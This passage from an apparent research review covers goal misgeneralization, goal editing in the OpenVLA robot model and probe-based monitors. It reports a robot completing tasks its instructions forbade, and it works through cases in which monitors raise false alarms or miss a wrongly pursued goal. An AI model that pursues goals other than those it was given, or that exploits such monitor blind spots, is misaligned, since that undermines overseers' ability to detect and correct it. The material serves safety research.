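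The proposed alternative has an adversary choose levels to maximise the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in exactly the levels where the goals diverge, so the adversary selects those levels and the agent must improve on them. The paper proves that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent observes which level it is in. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that has to infer the level, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

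The experiments used three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the corner in one and on a dish in another. In the third, agents collected keys to open chests, and there were usually many chests and few keys. The share of levels that separate the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training misgeneralized until this share reached about 10% in the corner and chest tasks, and 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method already worked at 1%. The best combination, which edited existing levels and used the highest achievable return, was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

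In practice, the adversary must estimate the highest achievable return. One version used the best return the agent had ever earned on a level. This failed in the chest task, where high returns rarely happen by chance, and the level-editing method did worse than standard training. When no training level separated the goals, the adversary could help only if its edits could create a level that did.

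The method also requires a correct reward in these unusual levels. It works without a clean split, but it does not identify the fault, because a misjudged position, a wrong goal and poor jumping can all cause high regret.

### Changing a robot's goal

In the CoinRun and maze experiments, agents received no explicit goal. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a robot model that receives its goal as a written instruction. The model takes the instruction and a camera image and outputs movements of a robot arm. The researchers used a version fine-tuned on ten simulated tasks in a single scene, so only the instruction determines which task to do. They labelled each run by the task the robot completed first, or as a stall if it completed none.

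With ordinary instructions, the robot succeeded in 78% of 352 runs. With prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. None of the fine-tuning instructions contained a negation. In another 285 runs, the instruction changed partway through. The robot followed the new instruction in 99 (35%), stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23.

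The word "not" didn't change what the robot did, although a linear classifier could detect it in the activations with an accuracy of 1.00 at layer 4 and 0.76 at layer 28. A probe for the goal gave similar readings for "X" and "not X".

To find where the goal affects the movement, Srivastava and Aqlan replaced activations with those from a run with a different instruction. They measured how far this shifted the first action on a scale from 0 (the old choice) to 1 (the new one).

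| Replaced activations | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction words that differ | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | not given | 0.77 |

The information therefore moves from the instruction to the end of the prompt between layers 12 and 16. In a further test over whole runs, adding a fixed vector at the instruction words at layer 8 made the robot complete the other task in 12 of 18 runs. The vectors came from other episodes, so they did not contain a path for the current scene. This is good evidence of retargeting, although the robot had already been trained on both goals.

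Between layers 12 and 20, fixed vectors and one-time replacements before the first action succeeded in none of 158 runs. The model outputs each movement as several tokens, one per dimension. A layer-16 replacement at the last prompt token transferred 95% of the change in the first dimension but at most 4% in the other five. The later action tokens could still use the original instruction.

Replacing the activations at every action token succeeded in 7 of 18 runs at layer 16 and in 15 of 18 at layer 24. This is weaker evidence of an editable goal, because the layer 24 activations are close to the output and were copied from a run that already had the new instruction. The edits that worked best were close to rewriting either the instruction or the action. The researchers did not find a single place in the middle of the computation where one fixed edit changed the goal for the rest of it. Most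 of the editing tests had only 18 runs, so even zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 18%.

### Monitoring the goal that drives the actions

Srivastava and Aqlan also used the goal probe as a monitor. It compares two probabilities:

score = log(highest probability of a ruled-out goal) − log(highest probability of an allowed goal)

The instruction "do X" allows only X, and "do not do X" allows the nine other tasks and doing nothing. If the probe assigns the forbidden task a probability of 0.73, the score is at least 1, since no allowed goal can have a probability above 0.27. The monitor raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for ten steps. The researchers set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 10% in ordinary runs.

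When the instruction prohibited a task, the monitor caught all 95 runs in which the robot did it anyway, but also raised an alarm in all 25 runs in which the robot stalled. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the instruction contains "not" would do equally well. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that the probe reflects the goal named in the instruction. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the robot stalled about as often with ordinary instructions and so might have attempted the forbidden task and failed. The labels record only what the robot completed, so they can't show whether this happened.

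An agent's instruction can state a different goal from the one that drives its actions. The goal that drives its actions explains what it does across situations, and changing that goal should change the behaviour. In one test, OpenVLA carried out a task it was told to avoid. In another, the instruction named a new combination of object and place, and the robot sometimes did a similar task from training instead. For example, when told to put the cream cheese on the stove, it put the bowl there. A monitor that reads the instruction back from the activations would miss such errors.

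The probe's training data did not separate the instructed goal from the goal behind the robot's movement. In the ordinary runs, every failure was a stall, so whenever the robot completed a task, it was the instructed one. A probe could therefore fit those examples by detecting either goal. Friedl and colleagues describe the same ambiguity, which here arises in the monitor's training.

Runs with a changed instruction are a better test, because the robot often failed to follow the new instruction. The table gives the probability that a monitor scores a run that ignored the change higher than a run that followed it. Guessing would give 0.5. Each comparison uses two runs from the same pair of tasks, because the robot always followed the change for some pairs and never did for others.

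| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.88 |
| External probe using the image and instruction | 0.87 |
| Positions of the objects and gripper | 0.79 |
| Time of the change | 0.76 |
| Probe for task success, layer 32 | 0.74 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.67 |
| Uncertainty of the actions | 0.59 |

The layer-32 probe must be detecting more than the new instruction, because the instruction was the same whether or not the robot followed it. But the external probe did about as well without access to the model. The layer-32 probe's estimated advantage was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.06). The camera image shows when the robot keeps reaching for the old object, so the layer-32 probe may be detecting the visible consequences of pursuing a goal rather than the goal itself.

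A model's internals may be more useful for detecting ordinary failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on another robot model to estimate how much of a task remains, using only successful runs. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls behind the usual schedule. In simulation, it distinguished failed from successful runs with a score of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the same method on the vision-language model underlying the robot model. On a real robot arm, it scored 0.78 at identifying the moments after a failure. These tests did not cover robots that competently did a different task from the one assigned. A robot that completed a forbidden task on schedule might never trigger the alarm. In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiment, a monitor based on action uncertainty flagged only 21% of forbidden executions.

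## What survives when the separation is only partial

Many of the edits and monitors in the earlier experiments worked only some of the time, or only at some layers. A partial separation would produce results like these. Its usefulness depends on where the separation fails, because a failure that does little harm to an audit can ruin retargeting.

### Where the separation can fail

A direct route lets some of the history reach the action without passing through the inferred environment. Meta-DT has one by design, since its transformer receives the recent history as well as z. Researchers have studied direct routes most closely in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict features people can name, such as a hooked beak, and then use them to predict a label, such as the species. The named features rarely contain everything the label depends on, so designers often add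 a bypass that carries other information from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes these bypasses as leakage, but argues that leakage can be harmless under certain conditions.

A network may also hold more than one copy of its belief. Correcting one copy then changes the action only partly, or not at all, which could explain why Arghal and colleagues never changed a move by patching a single layer. If an agent reasons in words, its text may hold another copy. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing the written reasoning strongly redirected an agent's preferences between actions. The effect was much smaller when the edit was to a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be.

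In other networks, the goal may affect the inference, as when a target of 132 dollars implied a loyal market. An owner who changes such a network's goal also unintentionally changes its inference.

Finally, the separation may hold only on familiar inputs. Mittal and colleagues' predictors used a correct z well within the training range but badly outside it. This failure is the easiest to miss because tests on ordinary histories will not reveal it.

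### Why the belief must be small and editable

Wu and colleagues point out that any policy fits the two-step form if the "belief" can be the whole history. The decision rule is then the entire network, so the two-step description is true but useless.

Suppose a shop has 50 days of prices and sales. If its belief consists of those 100 numbers, a manager who reads the belief sees only the sales ledger and can correct it only by entering false sales. A real estimate would be much smaller. If demand is linear and the noise is normal with a known variance, five numbers keep all the ledger's information about α and β: the number of days and the sums of the prices, the squared prices, the sales, and the prices multiplied by the sales. If only two markets are possible, one probability is enough, and the manager can change it directly. But a belief can also be too small for a new goal, for example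 if a network passes on only a price.

A second loophole is that matching a network to the two-step picture requires a map from its activations to variables such as "belief". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that the match is trivial if the map is unrestricted, because under mild conditions some map will align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, the maps predicted the effects of swapping activations almost perfectly even in networks with random weights. They also kept working on unseen test data, so held-out accuracy doesn't close this loophole. Allowing only linear maps would help, but it could miss a real belief that the network stores nonlinearly.

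### The pricing example with a leak

In the earlier example, demand is 1 − p in market E1 and 1 − 2p in market E2. A shop that gives E1 a probability of 0.9 charges 0.475. Now suppose that only 60% of the price follows the belief and goal that researchers can read and edit. The other 40% follows an old route, which keeps pricing for the original belief and the original goal:

price = 0.6 × (price implied by the readable belief and goal) + 0.4 × 0.475

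| Edit | Price with a clean split | Price with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Goal changed to profit, at a unit cost of 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.535 |
| Belief changed to 0.9 in E2 | 0.275 | 0.355 |

After the goal edit, the leaky shop behaves as if each unit cost 0.12 instead of 0.20. The belief edit also falls short, but if E2 is the true market, it still recovers most of the lost revenue. The original price earns 19% of the best possible revenue in that market, the leaky correction earns 82%, and a clean correction would earn 99%.

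An owner who knew the size of the leak could compensate for it when changing the goal, by entering a unit cost of 0.333 to bring the price to 0.575. A manager correcting the belief can't compensate in this way. To reach a price of 0.275, the readable route would have to supply a price of about 0.142, but no mixture of E1 and E2 implies a price below 0.25. Even complete certainty in E2 brings the price down only to 0.34.

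The linear mixture is an illustration, and real leaks need not have a constant size. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where an agent is going, using separate channels for the agent's beliefs, its desires and its path so far. The researchers edited the belief channel so that the agent believed its destination was closed, and left the other two channels unchanged. When the model was given a quarter of the path, the edit changed the goal prediction by −0.020 on test episodes and −0.023 for new agents. The effect was smaller with half of the path. The equivalent in the shop would be a leak that grows as the sales record gets longer.

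Real networks do not have to average, either. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that averaging two behaviours does not produce the rational behaviour for the combined goal. Averaging two prices still gives a sensible price, but a robot that averages a path to the left of a pillar with one to the right will walk into the pillar.

### When a correction makes things worse

With the linear leak, moving the belief towards the truth improved the price. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can also do harm.

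Suppose the readable belief is often wrong in E2, and the old route has learned to compensate by subtracting 0.20 from the price whenever the sales record looks like E2. When the belief wrongly gives E1 a probability of 0.9, the shop charges 0.475 − 0.20 = 0.275 and earns 99% of the best revenue. If a manager corrects the belief to give E2 a probability of 0.9, the old route still subtracts 0.20, so the price drops to 0.075 and revenue falls to 51% of the best.

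Verghese and colleagues prove by construction that correcting a feature while the bypass stays fixed can increase the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. Their cases satisfy one of the two proposed conditions for harmless leakage exactly and the other as closely as one likes. The proof does not establish how often training produces such cases.

Their experiments give some idea of how often harm occurs. They trained bird classifiers on sets of 50 named features, then corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders. One version, despite extra training to predict well once every feature was correct, did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for any correction that increased the error reduced this to 51.4%. These figures count even tiny increases, and most of the increases were small. The largest increase in the loss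 along each order averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed at about 78%.

Harm was greater when the named features left out more of what the label depends on. A pricing network would be at similar risk if its readable belief covered the slope of demand but not the size of the market, because it would have to carry information about market size outside that belief.

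### Edits that change several facts at once

An edit can also go wrong because the representation mixes facts together. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one internal coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a change meant for the cup also moves the knife. The representation still contains both positions, and a linear probe that reads all the coordinates together can recover them.

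The same thing can happen to α and β. Suppose a network stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2:

u = (α + β)/√2, v = (α − β)/√2

The network's estimate of the market is (1, 2), where u is 2.12 and v is −0.71, but the true market is (1, 1), where u is 1.41 and v is 0. If a researcher corrects only u, the estimate becomes (0.5, 1.5). The best price in that market is 0.17, but the price should have risen from 0.25 to 0.50.

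Zheng and colleagues address this by rotating the coordinates until each one affects as few observed variables as possible. They prove that this recovers the individual facts, up to their order and sign, if the network stores a rotated version of them, each fact affects a different set of observations, and a technical condition rules out exact cancellations. In simulations, the rotation improved editing, control, prediction and the detection of surprising events. But the method would not help a shop that observes only units sold, because α and β both affect only that observation.

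Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, show that a selective edit is possible even when a network spreads information widely. They trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding objects. To change one object's velocity, they edited the hidden state once, along only four directions, and let the network predict the next 12 steps unaided. The procedure met their criteria in two of three newly trained networks. Random edits of the same size failed in all three, and edits to the wrong object did not reproduce the intended effect.

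Velocity could be edited through those four directions, but it was not stored separately in them. Within one step, 97% to 98% of the edit's effect had spread to the rest of the hidden state, so an auditor who kept reading only the four directions would miss most of it.

Liu and Chen's attempt to edit position instead of velocity shows why such experiments need controls. The edited network passed the basic accuracy test every time, but so did a network with a random edit and one with no edit. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that the edit worked.

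### A two-way editing test

These failures suggest testing separation by editing the goal and the belief in turn. The researcher first changes the goal while keeping the history fixed, then reads the belief again. In the shop example, the reading should stay at 0.9. If it moves, either the goal is influencing the inference or the edit directly changed the belief as well as the goal.

The reading must be taken where the goal edit could affect it. If the goal comes after the sales record in a decision transformer's input, the causal mask prevents the goal from affecting the activations at the record's tokens, so a reading taken there would pass automatically. A reading at layer 8 would also pass automatically if the researcher edited the goal at layer 10.

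Next, the researcher changes the belief, leaves the goal alone and checks whether the action changes as that goal implies. A simple score for this is

follow-through = (new action − old action) / (implied action − old action)

For the leaky shop, this is (0.355 − 0.475)/(0.275 − 0.475) = 0.6. The goal edit also has a follow-through of 0.6, since it produced a change of 0.06 instead of the expected 0.10. In a real network, the two scores may differ. A low score for beliefs alone would suggest a second copy of the belief or a direct route from the history. A low score for goals alone would suggest that part of the decision rule has the old goal built in.

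A test of an edit needs to measure whether the action moves towards the right one for the new target, because the action can change without doing so. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary check on OpenVLA, the robot model from the goal-editing experiments, using 100 pairs of prompts with different targets. A probe could read the target from the activations. Replacing the layer-16 activations with those for the other target changed the robot's action by an average distance of 1.135, but moved it towards the right action in only 37% of cases. On average, the edited action was slightly further from the right one than the original had been (1.344 against 1.290).

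*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two further scores for the edit itself. Completeness measures how fully it changes the intended property, and selectivity measures how well it leaves other properties alone. The two can conflict, because a more powerful edit may be more complete but also do more damage to other properties (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024). A low follow-through can therefore mean that the network leaks or that the edit was too weak, and strengthening the edit may not show which. The test should also allow some tolerance, since the decision-pretrained transformers of Chen, Du and colleagues all failed exact tests for a posterior.

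The last step is to repeat both edits on unfamiliar inputs, such as new markets, longer sales records or new pairings of belief and goal. Liu and Chen did a limited version of this when they fitted their editing procedure only to single velocity changes and then used it to combine two. In networks also trained only on single changes, the combined edit met the criteria in about 90% of cases.

If designers built the bypass themselves, they can measure its influence without editing the belief. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the bypass signal with one that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly on this measure, even on a task where the named features were sufficient. Penalising disagreement between the predictions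 made with and without the original signal raised the score and made corrections to the features more effective.

They also found that a decision stage that is too simple forces a model to use its bypass. For example, a purely linear stage can't compute the ratio α/(2β), so a pricing network with such a stage would have to get its price through the bypass, even if its estimates of α and β were accurate.

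With 1,000 test cases, the inequality Debot and Marra use puts the true value of such a score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured value at 95% confidence, rather than the two points they state. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test cases, so the separation could still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### What each use needs

The amount of follow-through needed depends on the use. The table gives approximate minimum scores for the shop, assuming the linear leak and a starting price of 0.475.

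| Use | Requirement | Follow-through needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about a wrong belief | The belief affects the price | Belief edits: clearly better than random edits |
| Correct a wrong belief | Earn 95% of the best revenue in E2 | Belief edits: 0.85 |
| Change the goal to profit | Price within 0.01 of 0.575 | Goal edits: 0.90 |
| Withdraw the product from sale | Sell at most 0.01 units a day in E1 | Goal edits: 0.98 |
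| Distinguish a profit goal from a revenue goal | Leak shifts the price by less than 0.05 | Belief edits: 0.75 |

Retargeting also requires the belief to stay put when the goal changes. Otherwise the shop may pursue the new goal in the wrong market.

Leaks harm audits least, provided that people use audits only to raise alarms. A manager who sees a belief of 0.9 in E1 and knows that the market is E2 has found a real error, even if the belief controls only 60% of the price. She can stop the sale or set the price herself. But a correct belief doesn't show that the price is safe. The belief might be 0.9 in E2, as it should be, while the old route still prices for E1. The shop then charges 0.355 and earns 18% less than the best possible revenue.

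To certify a price, an auditor would need a limit on the leak that holds for every input. Suppose she knows that the old route never controls more than 40% of the price and always supplies a price between 0.25 and 0.50. If the readable belief assigns all its probability to E2, the shop charges at most 0.35 and, if the market really is E2, earns at least 84% of the best possible revenue. An average follow-through of 0.6 doesn't guarantee this, because the leak could be much larger for some inputs.

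After retargeting, the old goal still influences the price, and the damage depends on how far apart the old and new goals are. Revenue and profit call for similar prices, so in E1 the leaky price of 0.535 still earns 97% of the best profit, which is acceptable. If the product turns out to be dangerous and the owner wants to stop selling it, the price should be 1, but the leaky shop charges 0.79. In E1 it would still sell 0.21 units a day, 40% of what it sold before, which is unacceptable.

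The detection of goal misgeneralization suffers from both false alarms and missed errors. The monitor works out the price that the intended goal implies for the readable belief, and raises an alarm if the actual price is more than 0.05 higher. Suppose the shop has the intended revenue goal, its readable belief is 0.9 in E2, and its old route is still pricing for E1. It charges 0.355 instead of 0.275, so the monitor wrongly reports a different goal. Now suppose the shop pursues profit by both routes, its readable belief is 0.9 in E1, and its old route assigns 0.9 to E2. It charges

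0.6 × 0.575 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.495

This is only 0.02 above the price that the revenue goal implies, so the monitor fails to detect the wrong goal. Giving the network a fabricated sales record that points overwhelmingly to one market can reduce both errors. If both routes then infer the same market, any remaining gap in the price comes from the goal or the decision rule.

### Whether retargeting degrades gracefully

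The commenter who doubted that AI systems would contain a retargetable search also objected that retargeting needs stronger interpretability tools than some other alignment schemes do. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Even if the debaters can prove only that certain neurons are active, one of them can point out that its opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such limited information, because someone who knows only that one neuron is active still doesn't know how to give a search process a new target.

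The commenter added that, under some assumptions, this advantage might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point and on whether AI systems would contain such a search.

The pricing example partly answers the objection. An incomplete goal edit still moved the price 60% of the way, so an imperfect edit doesn't always make retargeting fail completely. But this helps only if partial movement is worth something, as it was for profit but not for the dangerous product. The answer also assumes that researchers have already found something to edit. The objection remains strong for tools that can read fragments of a network but can't change its goal.

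Another reply is that people can redirect a network without understanding where its goal is represented, as Poupart and colleagues did with their steering vectors. But a steering vector's effect is hard to predict in new environments, where a remnant of the old goal could matter most.

Wentworth and the commenter also discussed whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could retarget that person. The commenter expected that it wouldn't work, while Wentworth thought it basically would, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He argued that people already work out how to do all sorts of tasks, so they must have a search process that accepts new targets. But he also said that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers rather than searching. If a trained network worked like this, a new target would change what it does when it searches, but its stored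 answers would continue to serve the old goal, as the old route does in the shop.

Weak tools could still make an imperfect goal edit safer. If tests show a follow-through of 0.6, the owner of the dangerous product knows not to rely on the edit and can block sales directly. This requires a test in which the two goals call for clearly different actions, because even a large leak would be hard to notice if the actions were nearly the same.
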